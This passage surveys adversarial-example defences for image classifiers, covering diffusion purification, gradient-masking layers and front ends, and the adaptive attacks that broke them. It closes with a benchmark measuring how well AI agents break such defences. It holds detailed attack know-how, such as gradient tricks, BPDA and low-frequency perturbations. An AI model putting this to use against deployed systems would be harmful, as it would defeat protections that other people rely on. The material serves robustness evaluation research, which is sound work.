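| ImageNet, 3.0 | Adversarial | No | 55.0% | 27.6% | 27.6% |
| ImageNet, 3.0 | Adversarial | Yes | 55.1% | 43.3% | 37.5% |
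| ImageNet, 3.0 | Pre-emptive | Yes | 61.6% | 43.6% | 47.5% |

In the last row, the aware attacker does less damage than the unaware one. The two columns measure distance from different points. On ImageNet, the unaware attacker's image may be up to 6.0 from the original, while the aware attacker's must be within 3.0 of it. The lower damage therefore doesn't suggest a faulty attack, as it normally would.

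Protection against an attacker who knows about the defense depends on the original image staying secret. Anyone who obtains it can attack it directly, and accuracy falls to that of the network without input modification. For a linear classifier, the attacker can recover the original from the modified image by subtracting η w/‖w‖. Reconstruction also worked well on CIFAR-10 when the search started from the original. When it started from a random point, about 80% of the reconstructions were close to 0.5 away from the original, which is the whole attack budget. Most of the attacked images then fell outside the allowed ball and counted as failures, even if they fooled the classifier.

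Under L-infinity, the aware attack left accuracy at its clean value on both datasets. A single entry too far from the original invalidates the attack in that norm, so the result probably reflects a weak attack more than a strong defence. A stronger attack could lower the L2 figures too, for example by generating many plausible originals and looking for an image close to most of them.

Randomised smoothing gives firmer evidence because it proves robustness instead of testing it with an attack. With σ = 0.25 on CIFAR-10, modifying the images raised certified accuracy at an L2 radius of 0.5 from 55.6% to 78.0%. With σ = 1.0 on ImageNet, certified accuracy at a radius of 3.0 rose from 12.7% to 27.9%. However, these certificates cover a ball around the modified image, not the original. An image within 0.5 of the original can be up to 1.0 from the modified one, so on CIFAR-10 the proof rules out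 only some of the attacks available to someone who knows the images are modified.

Later methods aim for speed and protection that carries over to other classifiers. *Fast Preemptive Robustification* (2026) groups them as pre-attack defences, which strengthen the image instead of the model. *Minimal Cascade Gradient Smoothing for Fast Transferable Preemptive Adversarial Defense* (2024) tests its method with an attack that applies the defence again to the protected image, to estimate the original modification and undo it. The attack partly removed the protection when the attacker knew the defence's budget and had the gradients of the network used to compute the modification. The paper calls these assumptions unrealistic, but they are standard in white-box evaluation.

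## Diffusion purification

Purification with a generative model brought the largest real improvement of the nine test-time defences that Croce and colleagues re-tested. Defense-GAN had applied the same idea to MNIST digits. Most purifiers now use diffusion models, which generate much better photographs.

As in denoised smoothing, the diffusion model learns to recover a photograph x from √α_t · x + √(1 − α_t) · noise, where the time t runs from 0 to 1. A forward process adds the noise, and a reverse process removes it in many small steps. If the denoising were perfect, the images at each reverse step would have the same distribution as real photographs mixed with noise at that step's level.

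### DiffPure

Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, proposed starting the reverse process from a partly noisy version of the received image. Their defence, DiffPure, has three steps:

1. Mix the received image with noise up to a chosen level t*.
2. Run the reverse process from t* back to 0, in steps of 0.001.
3. Classify the result with an ordinary network.

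Neither the diffusion model nor the classifier needs training on attacked images. Against L2 attacks on CIFAR-10, Nie and colleagues set t* to 0.075, so the denoising network runs 75 times per image. With the usual noise schedule, α_t is then about 0.94. Diffusion models normally rescale pixel values to between −1 and 1. On the 0 to 1 scale, the noise has a standard deviation of about 0.13 per entry and a typical L2 norm of 7.1, 14 times the attack budget of 0.5.

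### How much noise to add

The noise must be strong enough to disrupt the perturbation but weak enough to preserve the object. With a WideResNet-28-10 classifier, clean accuracy was 91.0% at t* = 0.075 and 89.0% at t* = 0.1. As t* increased, robust accuracy rose and then fell.

Nie and colleagues prove that the forward process brings the distribution of attacked images steadily closer to that of clean ones. They measure the difference with the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions match. For a single image and a perturbation δ, the noisy copies of x and of x + δ form two Gaussian clouds, and the divergence between them is

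‖δ‖² / (2σ²)

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise relative to the image. More noise makes this smaller.

The theorem gives the direction of the change but not the size of the difference at t*. With σ = 0.128 and ‖δ‖ = 0.5, the centres of the two clouds of noisy copies are still 3.9 standard deviations apart. Someone who knew both images could tell which one a noisy copy came from about 97% of the time. At this noise level, randomised smoothing with 100,000 copies can certify a radius of at most 3.81σ, or 0.49, which is just short of 0.5. The noise alone is therefore not enough, and DiffPure's robustness depends on what the denoiser does with the remaining perturbation.

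A second theorem bounds the distance between the purified image and the original by the length of the perturbation plus two terms that grow with t*. For DiffPure's L2 setting and a failure probability of 1%, one of those terms alone is about 10 on the 0 to 1 scale. The bound is a reason to keep t* small, but it is far too loose to show that purification preserves the label.

### Computing the gradient

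An adaptive attacker has to differentiate through every run of the denoiser. Ordinary backpropagation stores the intermediate values of all 75 runs, so its memory use grows with the number of runs. Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, could fit only 20 into 40 GB. There are four ways around the problem:

- BPDA treats the whole purifier as the identity function on the backward pass.
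- The adjoint method, which Nie and colleagues used, solves a companion equation that recomputes the intermediate images instead of storing them. Numerical errors can make the recomputed images drift away from the original ones, and the gradient is then wrong.
- A surrogate process, proposed by Lee and Kim, removes the same amount of noise in fewer, longer steps, which leaves enough memory for ordinary backpropagation.
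- Checkpointing stores only the image at each step and reruns that step when the backward pass reaches it. The gradient is exact if the code is correct, but the denoiser has to run twice.

The choice makes a large difference. The table shows DiffPure's accuracy on 512 CIFAR-10 images under an L-infinity budget of 8/255, with a WideResNet-28-10 and 20 EOT samples. BPDA ran for 100 steps and the PGD attacks for 200.

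| Gradient | Denoising step in the attack | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| BPDA | None | 81.45% |
| Adjoint | 0.001 | 74.38% |
| Surrogate | 0.025 | 62.93% |
| Surrogate | 0.010 | 50.12% |
| Surrogate | 0.005 | 46.84% |

The surrogate gradients are approximate, but they can work almost as well as exact ones. Lee and Kim were able to use full backpropagation on a deterministic version of the defence. Its accuracy under attack was 35.96% with full backpropagation, 36.41% with a surrogate and 70.47% with the adjoint method.

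Randomness further increases the computation an attack needs, because each purification draws new noise and the attacker has to average over several draws. With 200 attack steps, 20 EOT samples and 30 denoiser runs, a single experiment took Lee and Kim almost ten days on an A100 GPU. *DiffAttack* (2023) identifies vanishing and exploding gradients as another obstacle for the attacker.

Nie and colleagues believed that DiffPure's randomness itself protected the classifier. Under AutoAttack at the same L-infinity budget, DiffPure had 70.64% accuracy and its deterministic version only 39.86%. With Lee and Kim's gradients, the figures were 46.84% and 35.96%, so the gap shrank from 31 points to 11. Most of the apparent benefit of randomness came from attacks that handled it badly. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) also discusses the concern that randomness masks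 gradients in these evaluations.

### The L2 results at a budget of 0.5

The table lists DiffPure's accuracy on CIFAR-10 under L2 attacks with a budget of 0.5. All tests used 20 EOT samples and 512 images. The step count for Nie and colleagues is AutoAttack's default.

| Evaluation | Classifier | Gradient | Attack | Steps | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nie and colleagues | WideResNet-28-10 | Adjoint | AutoAttack | 100 | 78.58% |
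| Lee and Kim | WideResNet-28-10 | Surrogate | AutoAttack | 100 | 81.70% |
| Lee and Kim | WideResNet-28-10 | Surrogate | PGD | 200 | 79.45% |
| Nie and colleagues | WideResNet-70-16 | Adjoint | AutoAttack | 100 | 80.60% |
| Lee and Kim | WideResNet-70-16 | Surrogate | AutoAttack | 100 | 83.06% |
| Lee and Kim | WideResNet-70-16 | Surrogate | PGD | 200 | 82.97% |

The attack that cut DiffPure's L-infinity accuracy by more than 20 points did not lower its L2 accuracy. The small increases in L2 accuracy could be sampling noise, since the standard error with 512 images is about 1.8 points.

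The budget is part of the explanation, because an L-infinity perturbation of 8/255 can have an L2 norm more than three times the L2 budget. Much of the L2 robustness is also plausibly real. The diffusion denoiser that Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues used for randomised smoothing has 63% certified accuracy at a radius of 0.5. That certificate does not cover DiffPure's single draw, but it shows that adding noise and denoising can give real robustness at this distance.

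Nie and colleagues also reported 70.9% accuracy under AutoAttack at a larger L2 budget of 1.0, with a ResNet-50 and t* = 0.125, compared with 47.8% for an adversarially trained network. Lee and Kim did not re-test this result, though doing so would be a harder test of the defence.

Lee and Kim proposed their own defence, which purifies the image eight times, adds less noise in the early rounds and takes a vote over ten runs. At an L2 budget of 0.5, it had 83.59% accuracy under PGD and 86.48% under AutoAttack with the WideResNet-28-10. The best adversarially trained network of similar size in their comparison had 78.80% under AutoAttack, which was lower than its accuracy under PGD. Under L-infinity, adversarial training did better, with 63.38% compared with 55.82% for their purifier.

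In *Keep It Real*, Räber, Aczel and colleagues (2025) object that Lee and Kim tested this defence only with the attack that had broken DiffPure. Lee and Kim tried six surrogate processes and reported the most damaging, but all six were variations on that attack. In a small ImageNet test with an L-infinity budget of 8/255, Räber and colleagues reduced the defence's accuracy to about 20%.

Combining purification with adversarial training does not reliably help. Nie and colleagues reported gains under both norms. When Lee and Kim re-tested the combination under L-infinity at 8/255, purification lowered one robust network's accuracy from 69.0% to 58.2% at t* = 0.1 and to 53.0% at t* = 0.2.

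### Why the denoiser is itself a target

At the NeurIPS conference in 2025, three researchers at the University of Waterloo challenged the theory behind these defences. Kassis, Hengartner and Yu, in *DiffBreak*, start from what a perfect denoiser would do. The probability that purifying x gives the image x̂ would be proportional to

p(x̂) · exp(−α ‖x̂ − x‖² / (2(1 − α)))

where p is the density of natural images and α is the value of α_t at t*. An unnatural image has a tiny p, so the purifier would almost never produce one. Earlier researchers had therefore treated the purifier as a fixed filter that attackers could only try to slip past.

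But a real denoiser is a trained network with errors of its own, and the attacker chooses its input. The argument has three steps:

1. The attacker maximises the average probability of a wrong label over all the purified images that x might produce.
2. That average can be rewritten as an average over whole sequences of intermediate images, from t* down to 0.
3. The gradient of the average is the average of the gradients along those sequences, and each of these passes through the denoiser at every step.

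Following this gradient changes the denoiser's outputs for that image, much as adjusting the denoiser's weights would. The purified images then stop following the natural distribution, so the formula no longer protects the classifier.

The theorem describes what the attack optimises, but only experiments can show how far a perturbation of L2 norm 0.5 can push the output. Even a perfect denoiser would not rule out attacks, because classifiers also mislabel some natural images. The attacker could steer the output towards one of these images, just as the attack on Defense-GAN found adversarial examples among the generator's own images.

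### Five errors in earlier gradients

Kassis and colleagues looked for reasons why earlier attacks had done less damage than their theory suggested. They found five problems in the gradient code, which they fixed in a checkpointing tool called DiffGrad:

- Attackers averaged too few noise draws, because standard attack software processed them one at a time. DiffGrad runs them in parallel and can use up to 128 on CIFAR-10.
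- A popular software library rounds the time values. Checkpointing code that ignores this reruns the denoiser at slightly different times from the original pass.
- Some code drew new noise when it reran a step. This hardly affects plain DiffPure, but it can bias the gradient for purifiers whose later calculations depend on the noise.
- Guided purifiers use the received image a second time, to keep the output close to it. Earlier code left this path out of the gradient, partly because it requires second derivatives, which standard software turns off by default.
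- The code for an earlier attack, DiffHammer, used a faulty version of Lee and Kim's surrogate where it should have computed exact gradients.

For plain DiffPure, the corrections make an attack little stronger than a well-made surrogate does. Kassis and colleagues measured 48.05% accuracy on 256 CIFAR-10 images under ten steps of AutoAttack at an L-infinity budget of 8/255. Lee and Kim had found 46.84% and 51.13% for their two classifiers. *ADBM* (2024) reports an attack that lowered the 51.13% to 45.83%.

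Omitting the guidance path from the gradient mattered far more. MimicDiffusion generates its output from pure noise and uses the received image only as guidance, so the omission left the attacker with no gradient with respect to the image. Its published L-infinity accuracy was 92.67%. With the correct gradient and 128 purifications of each image, a majority of the purified copies were classified correctly for only 25.78% of images.

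### One purification or a majority vote

DiffPure purifies an image once and classifies the result. Most evaluations do the same with the final adversarial image, so a correct classification counts as robustness even if it came from a lucky noise draw. Kassis and colleagues purified each attacked image ten times. They report how often all ten results were correct, which is the relevant measure when an attacker can keep resubmitting the image, and how often the majority label was correct. The table gives L-infinity results at 8/255 on 256 CIFAR-10 images with a WideResNet-70-16, attacked with up to 100 steps of AutoAttack using exact gradients and ten EOT samples.

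| Defence | All ten correct | Majority correct |
|---|---|---|
| DiffPure | 17.19% | 39.45% |
| GDMP, a guided purifier | 7.03% | 16.80% |

The middle column is a severe test, since a single misclassification in ten draws counts as a failure. Kassis and colleagues recommend deploying the majority vote, which resembles randomised smoothing but uses far fewer samples and provides no certificate. DiffPure still isn't robust under L-infinity attacks with majority voting. Lee and Kim had already found that combining several runs improved clean accuracy but left L-infinity robustness about the same.

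Kassis and colleagues concentrated on L-infinity attacks because earlier studies had found them more effective against purification. DiffPure's accuracy of about 79% at an L2 budget of 0.5 therefore still comes from tests that used surrogate gradients and purified each input once. Requiring each input to be classified correctly after all of ten purifications could only lower that figure.

### A low-frequency attack outside the L2 ball

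The majority vote helps because noise drowns out large changes to individual pixels. Kassis and colleagues therefore designed an attack that spreads its changes over neighbouring pixels. It passes the image through a chain of filters that replace each pixel with a weighted average of the pixels around it. The attacker uses gradient descent to learn separate weights for each pixel. The attacker also learns a perturbation and adds it to the image before the filters, which smooth it out.

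The attack can change an image by at most 0.05 on LPIPS, a measure of visual similarity based on a neural network's activations. On CIFAR-10, with 128 EOT samples and a majority vote over 128 purifications, DiffPure's accuracy fell to 2.73% with one classifier and 3.13% with the other. An adversarially trained classifier did not help, and accuracy was 0.78%.

The attack shows that DiffPure can fail on changes designed to be invisible, which counts against the hope that purification would work regardless of the type of attack. It doesn't refute a claim about perturbations with an L2 norm of 0.5, because it has no L2 limit and smooth changes can have a large norm without being obvious. For example, brightening every entry of a CIFAR-10 image by 0.03 gives an L2 norm of 1.7. The result also suggests a stronger L2 attack, which would shape the perturbation with the same filters and then shrink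 it to a norm of 0.5.

### Newer purifiers and ten-step attacks

Adversarial perturbations tend to be concentrated in an image's high frequencies, which carry its fine detail. *MANI-Pure* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) uses this to decide where to add noise. It splits the received image into frequency bands and adds more noise to the weaker ones. During the reverse process, it repeatedly copies the strength of the low frequencies from the received image to preserve the overall shapes.

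With the CLIP model ViT-L/14 as the classifier, the reported clean accuracy on 512 CIFAR-10 images is 94.14%. At an L2 budget of 0.5, the reported accuracy is 92.58% under ten steps of PGD with ten EOT samples, and 93.16% under AutoAttack. Taken at face value, these figures would put the defense several percentage points above the best adversarially trained network.

The PGD attack was almost certainly too weak. It left undefended CLIP with 55.86% accuracy, while AutoAttack reduced that accuracy to zero. The step length may explain this. Huang and colleagues give 0.007 for all attacks unless they state otherwise. With the usual normalised L2 update, ten such steps cover at most 0.07, a seventh of the budget. Lee and Kim used the same step length but took 200 steps, enough to cross the whole ball.

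Huang and colleagues' AutoAttack result isn't reliable either, because they ran the standard version, whereas Lee and Kim used the version for randomised defences. Huang and colleagues justify using ten PGD steps by showing that more steps barely changed the purifiers' accuracy. But accuracy would also barely change if the gradients were poor, because extra steps in a bad direction don't strengthen the attack.

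An attacker who knows about MANI-Pure would also avoid the high frequencies. The defence is based on an observation about standard attacks, which are not designed to favour smooth perturbations. The Waterloo attack shows that low-frequency changes can survive purification, and MANI-Pure is designed to preserve part of that range. On ImageNet, MANI-Pure had 70.8% accuracy under the same PGD attack, but the L2 budget was again 0.5, a sixth of the usual 3.0.

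Guidance can similarly lower accuracy, because an output that stays close to the received image also stays close to the perturbation. Lee and Kim tested GDMP at an L-infinity budget of 8/255 and found 38.44% accuracy without guidance, 24.06% with guidance based on squared distance from the received image, and 6.88% with guidance based on structural similarity. In *Robust Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, Lin, Tao and colleagues (2024) try to avoid this by training a separate network to provide the guidance, penalising large differences between its outputs for a clean image and an attacked one.

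A study of web agents shows how much an evaluation can overstate robustness when the attacker ignores the purifier. In *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification*, Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026) had a vision-language model choose one of five products on a web page while an attacker altered the photograph of a wrong one. With an L-infinity budget of 64/255, a diffusion purifier kept accuracy at 87.5% against attackers who did not know about it. An adaptive attack with 60 steps and two noise draws per step reduced accuracy to 57.5% on the same 60 pages.

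### Classifying with the diffusion model itself

A diffusion model can also replace the classifier. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* mentions this as a separate use from purification. The robust diffusion classifier, from Chen, Dong and colleagues (2024), needs a diffusion model that takes a class label as an extra input:

1. Move the image slightly to make it more likely under the diffusion model.
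2. Add noise at many different levels.
3. For each class y, have the model predict the noise given that label, and add up the weighted squared errors into a total e_y.
4. Convert the totals into probabilities.

A lower error means that the image is more likely under that class. If all classes are equally common, Bayes' theorem gives

p(y | x) ≈ exp(−e_y) / (exp(−e₁) + … + exp(−e_K))

With two classes and totals of 20 and 21, the first class gets a probability of 0.73.

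The noise levels in step 3 are independent of one another, so an attacker can compute the gradient for each one separately and add them up, which avoids the memory problem of DiffPure. The attacker still has to differentiate through the optimisation loop in step 1. The number of network runs also grows with the number of classes. With 100 noise levels, it is 1,000 for ten classes and 100,000 for ImageNet's thousand.

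Other researchers have derived L2 certificates for diffusion classifiers and purifiers. Kassis and colleagues point out that these certificates cover only small perturbations and require thousands of samples per image.

### Compression and realism

Image compression discards detail, so it might discard adversarial perturbations too. The simplest version, JPEG, failed against adaptive attacks in 2018. Some modern neural compressors fill in realistic texture when they rebuild the image, as diffusion models do. Räber and colleagues tested whether this realism affects robustness.

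One compressor, CRDR, has a setting that controls how realistic its output is. They placed it in front of a ResNet-50 and attacked both together with PGD on 5,000 ImageNet images, under an L-infinity budget of 4/255:

| PGD steps | Low realism | High realism |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 46.14% | 62.02% |
| 10 | 16.24% | 36.10% |
| 50 | 9.38% | 23.30% |
| 100 | 8.24% | 20.84% |
| 400 | 7.68% | 19.22% |

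Realism improves clean accuracy, but that accounts for only some of the difference. Of the images that each version classified correctly without an attack, the low-realism version still classified 17% correctly after 400 attack steps, and the high-realism version 31%. The table also shows that a ten-step attack overstates the realistic version's robustness, since its measured accuracy is nearly twice as high after ten steps as after 400.

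The plain Hyperprior compressor looked much stronger at first, with 78.92% accuracy after 400 attack steps. But replacing its gradients with random numbers gave almost the same result, so the gradients were useless to the attacker. Räber and colleagues then trained a second network to imitate the compressor and used it for the backward pass, a form of BPDA. Ten steps of this attack reduced accuracy to 0.98%. The same approach was less effective against CRDR at this budget than using CRDR's true gradients.

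They conclude that realism makes a classifier harder to attack without masking its gradients. Part of their evidence is that CRDR's accuracy was only 1.3% after 400 steps at a budget of 16/255, which shows that the optimiser can find adversarial examples when they are plentiful. It could still miss some at smaller budgets. The loss surface was about six times as uneven with CRDR as without it, but no more uneven at high realism than at low.

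Compression is at least practical to test thoroughly. CRDR processes 100 images in 1.5 seconds, while Lee and Kim's purifier takes more than an hour, and CRDR uses no random draws that the attacker would have to average over. Adding CRDR to robust networks from RobustBench lowered the accuracy of every one tested. All of these attacks used L-infinity budgets, so it is unknown whether realism also helps against L2 perturbations.

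## Layers added to trained classifiers, and automated adaptive attacks

A diffusion purifier runs a large network dozens of times per image. Other additions to a trained classifier need almost no extra computation, yet some have raised robust accuracy under AutoAttack by between one and more than seventy percentage points. These gains disappeared when researchers designed attacks specifically for the additions.

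### MeanSparse

MeanSparse is a layer for networks that have already gone through adversarial training. It uses the mean μ and standard deviation σ of each channel's activations over the training images. At test time it changes an activation a according to one rule:

a becomes μ if |a − μ| ≤ ασ, and stays a otherwise

where α sets the width of the window around the mean. The idea is that small variations around the mean contribute little to clean accuracy, while an attacker can exploit many of them at once.

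Suppose a channel has a mean of 0.5 and its window extends 0.2 to either side:

| Activation | Output | Slope |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 0.60 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 0.69 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 0.71 | 0.71 | 1 |

Inside the window the output is constant, so its derivative is zero and backpropagation passes no gradient through that activation. If the activations are normally distributed and α is 0.25, about a fifth of them fall inside the window. The others still carry a gradient, so the network as a whole satisfies RobustBench's rule that gradients should generally not be zero. But the attacker can't tell from the gradient what would happen if a flattened activation left its window. In the example, raising the activation from 0.69 to 0.71 raises the output by 0.21, about ten times as much as without the layer.

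BPDA handles this the way it handles rounding, here using a slope of 1 on the backward pass. RobustBench lists results from such attacks on two CIFAR-10 networks, and its CIFAR-100 ranking includes a third. The L2 row combines the AutoAttack score from Bunzel's comparison with two figures from the model list that Croce and colleagues distribute with the benchmark.

| Dataset and budget | Network | Without MeanSparse | With it, AutoAttack | With it, lowest listed |
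|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity 8/255 | WideResNet-94-16 | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity 8/255 | RaWideResNet-70-16 | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| CIFAR-100, L-infinity 8/255 | WideResNet-70-16 | 42.66% | 44.78% | 42.25% |
| CIFAR-10, L2 0.5 | WideResNet-70-16 | 84.97% | 87.28% | 84.33% |

In every row, the layer seems to add one to two points under AutoAttack, but its final robust accuracy is lower than that of the network without it. The model list doesn't specify which attack produced the L2 figure of 84.33%, but it was probably BPDA, which produced the list's figures for all three L-infinity networks. The base network in the L2 row is apparently the one by Wang and colleagues, which had a robust accuracy of 84.86% at the slightly larger budget of 128/255.

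The L2 result means MeanSparse's 87.28% no longer counts as the CIFAR-10 record, so the 2025 transformer now ranks first with 86.06% under AutoAttack. The top ImageNet entry may need the same correction. The model list gives 58.92% for a Swin transformer with MeanSparse and 59.56% for one without it, at an L-infinity budget of 4/255. The 62.12% reported for the leading MeanSparse model is therefore probably another AutoAttack score that a later attack has lowered.

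There is no sign that MeanSparse helps, but the results don't establish that it does harm, because most of the final deficits are below one point and the base networks have not all faced the same attacks. AutoAttack's gradient-free component, Square Attack, did not expose the problem, probably because it is weaker than gradient attacks on adversarially trained networks. It can expose a defence when gradient attacks miss nearly all the adversarial examples, but it can easily fail to do so when they miss only a few per cent.

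One addition that survived this kind of test is MixedNUTS, which blends an adversarially trained network with a more accurate ordinary one. When its own developers ran an adaptive version of AutoAttack, its accuracy on CIFAR-10 at an L-infinity budget of 8/255 fell only from 70.08% to 69.71%. Its advantage is a clean accuracy of 95.19%, about two points higher than that of the purely adversarially trained networks ranked near it.

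### A differentiable front end

MeanSparse has an obvious flat region that an attacker can look for. In *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks*, Boytsov, Joshi and Condessa (2024) produced much stronger gradient masking with a network that has no such region. They wanted to document how far a standard evaluation could go wrong, not to propose a defence.

They put a small denoising network in front of a trained classifier. It is fully convolutional and differentiable, with a skip connection that carries the image past the convolutions and combines it with their output. They then trained the front end as follows:

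1. Keep the classifier's weights fixed.
2. Attack the front end and classifier together with PGD.
3. Update only the front end to lower the loss on the attacked images.
4. Stop after at most one epoch, with a learning rate of around one millionth.

The result hardly changes the image, and clean accuracy stays the same. Skip connections normally help gradients flow through a deep network, so there is little reason to expect this one to block them. Yet the recipe worked every time, on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet and with several kinds of classifier.

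A function can stay very close to its input and still have a misleading slope. For a single number x, take

f(x) = x + 0.001 sin(2000x)

The output is never more than 0.001 away from x, but the derivative is 1 + 2 cos(2000x), which varies between −1 and 3 and has the wrong sign for a third of all inputs. Boytsov and colleagues did not establish what their front end does internally, but something similar would fit the results. The training setup also makes this likely, because a front end that barely changes the image can't move the classifier's decision boundary much. Disrupting the gradients that PGD follows is an easier way to reduce the training loss, much as in adversarial training with a one-step attack.

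An attacker can exploit the fact that f(x) ≈ x by ignoring the front end when computing gradients. Square Attack also works. To block that route, Boytsov and colleagues trained three such models and let the classifier pick one at random for each query. The table shows accuracy on 500 CIFAR-10 images at an L-infinity budget of 8/255:

| Classifier | Clean | PGD, 50 steps | Square Attack | BPDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
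| ResNet-18 | 91% | 0% | 1% | Not run |
| ResNet-18 with front end | 91% | 88% | 1% | 0% |
| Random choice of three ResNet-18s | 92% | 2% | 76% | Not run |
| Random choice of three with front ends | 91% | 89% | 74% | 3% |

The front end stops PGD but has almost no effect on Square Attack. Choosing one of the three ResNets at random for each query does stop Square Attack, which tries a change and keeps it if the loss improves. When the two queries being compared go to different networks, the change in loss is partly due to the switch of network. The random choice has little effect on PGD, which doesn't make such comparisons, and the ResNets are similar enough for one perturbation to fool all three. Together, the two additions defend against both the gradient attacks and Square Attack in AutoAttack. The last ensemble kept 70% accuracy under AutoAttack's gradient attacks for randomised models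 followed by Square Attack.

Adversarially training the classifier made the overestimate of robustness larger. When the classifiers were trained at an L-infinity budget of 2/255 and attacked at 8/255, the randomised ensemble had 94.4% accuracy on clean images and 90.8% under the same AutoAttack combination. Boytsov and colleagues then attacked the classifiers without their front ends and passed the resulting images to the full ensemble, whose accuracy fell to 18.2%. A single model with a front end had 92.4% accuracy under AutoAttack's gradient attacks. Square Attack lowered this to 41.0%, and accuracy on the transferred images was 15.2%.

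AutoAttack can handle randomness when gradients are not also masked. Boytsov and colleagues built randomized ensembles of three different architectures, adversarially trained but without front ends. At an L-infinity budget of 8/255, the ensembles kept about 65% accuracy under ordinary PGD, although their individual networks averaged between 30% and 52%. AutoAttack reduced the ensembles' accuracy to slightly below those averages. It overestimated robustness most when randomness and masked gradients occurred together.

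RobustBench doesn't accept randomised classifiers, but people also use AutoAttack outside the benchmark. When the software detects randomness, it prints an easily missed warning and recommends a version that contains only gradient attacks, which has no safeguard against masked gradients because it lacks Square Attack. Randomness can also be accidental, since a PyTorch model left in training mode may keep dropping random activations and so behave like a randomised ensemble.

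All of these tests used the L-infinity norm. Since L2 attacks also depend on the direction of the gradient, the front end would probably weaken L2 PGD too, but Boytsov and colleagues did not measure by how much. They did find a common warning sign in the L-infinity tests, where accuracy fell much more slowly with the front end than under ordinary adversarial training as the budget grew. It was still above zero at a budget of 1, which lets the attacker replace the whole image.

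### Gradients that look like the target class

Part of the evidence for "Ensemble everything everywhere", a 2024 defence, was how perturbations made against it looked. When an attacker starts from a blank image and maximises the score for "cat" without a distance limit, cat-like features appear. Adversarially trained networks often have this property, called perceptual alignment. The cat-like features also suggested that an optimiser could make progress against the defence, so its gradients did not seem to be masked.

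Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, describe how it works. The network receives several noisy copies of the image at different resolutions, and a separate linear classifier reads the activations at each of several layers. A rule called CrossMax combines their scores:

1. Subtract each layer's highest score from all its scores, so that its preferred class has a score of zero.
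2. For each class, subtract the highest score that any layer now gives it.
3. For each class, return the third-highest of the resulting scores.

CrossMax stops one fooled layer from deciding the label. But apart from the maxima it subtracts, the final score for a class depends on a single layer, and a small change to the image can switch which layer that is. The gradient therefore gives the attacker little guidance on how to fool the layers together. If a plain average replaces CrossMax, every layer contributes to the gradient.

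Zhang and colleagues attacked the averaged version and tested the resulting images on the real defence. They also averaged over the defence's random draws. The table shows accuracy on 100 test images at an L-infinity budget of 8/255. From the fourth row on, each attack adds to the one in the row above.

| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
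| PGD, 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| Gradients from the averaged version | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| EOT | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| Different loss and more computation | 11.3% | 13.8% |

Taking the worse result from this attack and a second team's attack left 10.9% and 13.6%. The defence had also failed Zimmermann and colleagues' test with planted adversarial examples, where the attack from its original evaluation found only 60% of them. Zhang and colleagues accept that the gradients are perceptually aligned but conclude that this does not prove robustness. ME-Net, an earlier defence with interpretable perturbations, had also proved only slightly robust. Zhang and colleagues did not test L2 perturbations.

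The attackers' first version also had an error. It ran several attacks in sequence and measured each perturbation from the previous attack's output instead of from the original image, so the total could grow with every stage. Some perturbations were ten times the allowed size. Stanislav Fort, one of the researchers behind the defence, found the bug. For the corrected version, the attackers saved their images to disk and used a separate program to check them against the original images and the unmodified defence. The same check is sensible for L2 attacks, where an error in the norm or the pixel scale can be just as large.

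### Can a program design the attack?

*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, the 2020 study that defeated thirteen defences, concluded that adaptive attacks cannot be automated. Some of its strategies worked on more than one defence, but no single strategy would have been enough for all thirteen.

One of the thirteen defences was k-Winners-Take-All, which keeps only the largest activations in each layer and sets the others to zero. A small change to the image can alter which activations are kept, so the gradients are unreliable. RobustBench lists 18.50% accuracy for the defence under AutoAttack, on CIFAR-10 with an L-infinity budget of 0.031. With more computation (thirty restarts of Square Attack and one more run of PGD), accuracy fell to 7.40%. The 2020 study's attack reduced accuracy to 0.16%, but it was run on a different network with the same defence, so the two figures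 are not directly comparable.

Zhang and colleagues take up another point from the 2020 study, that breaking a defence now seems to require mainly the rigorous application of known ideas rather than new ones. This is compatible with the claim that no fixed procedure will work, because someone still has to work out which technique fits which part of the defence. A language model that can read a paper, edit code and run experiments might be able to do that.

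*AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark that tests whether an AI agent can break defences against adversarial images. The agent receives the paper that describes a defence, along with code that implements it, and has to write a program that produces adversarial images. Scoring only requires running the defended classifier on those images and measuring its accuracy. Human researchers perform the same task when they break a defence, so success on the benchmark would directly show that an agent could do this work.

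The benchmark's defences come from a search of 612,495 research papers. A simple text classifier selected just over 10,000 that might concern adversarial machine learning, and a language model reduced these to 1,652 possible defence papers. Discarding papers without public code and near-duplicates left 211. Only 46 of these had code that could be made to run. The rest failed most often because the code relied on outdated software or came without adequate instructions. Some papers had more than one defence or implementation, so the benchmark has 51 real implementations.

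The duplicates removed from the benchmark included many variants of adversarial training that train the network differently but make no difference to an attacker. The benchmark is therefore a broad sample of defence ideas, and its average is a poor measure of how hard the strongest ones are to attack.

They added 24 defences from a self-study course. These use ideas from the published literature, but the course's authors had rewritten the code to be short and easy to analyse. Security researchers set each other similar puzzles in "capture the flag" contests. A later version of *AutoAdvExBench* reports results for newer agents. The table shows the share of defences that each agent broke:

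| Agent | Course exercises | Real implementations |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 75% | 13% |
| Best on real code in the first version | 54% | 21% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 79% | 30% |
| Strongest ensemble of agents | 87% | 37% |

Claude Opus 4 scored barely higher than Claude 3.5 Sonnet on the exercises but more than twice as high on real research code, so results on the exercises are a poor guide to performance on research code. These models date from 2024 and 2025, and AI agents have improved greatly since, so 37% is better read as a minimum for what agents can do in late 2026 than as an estimate.

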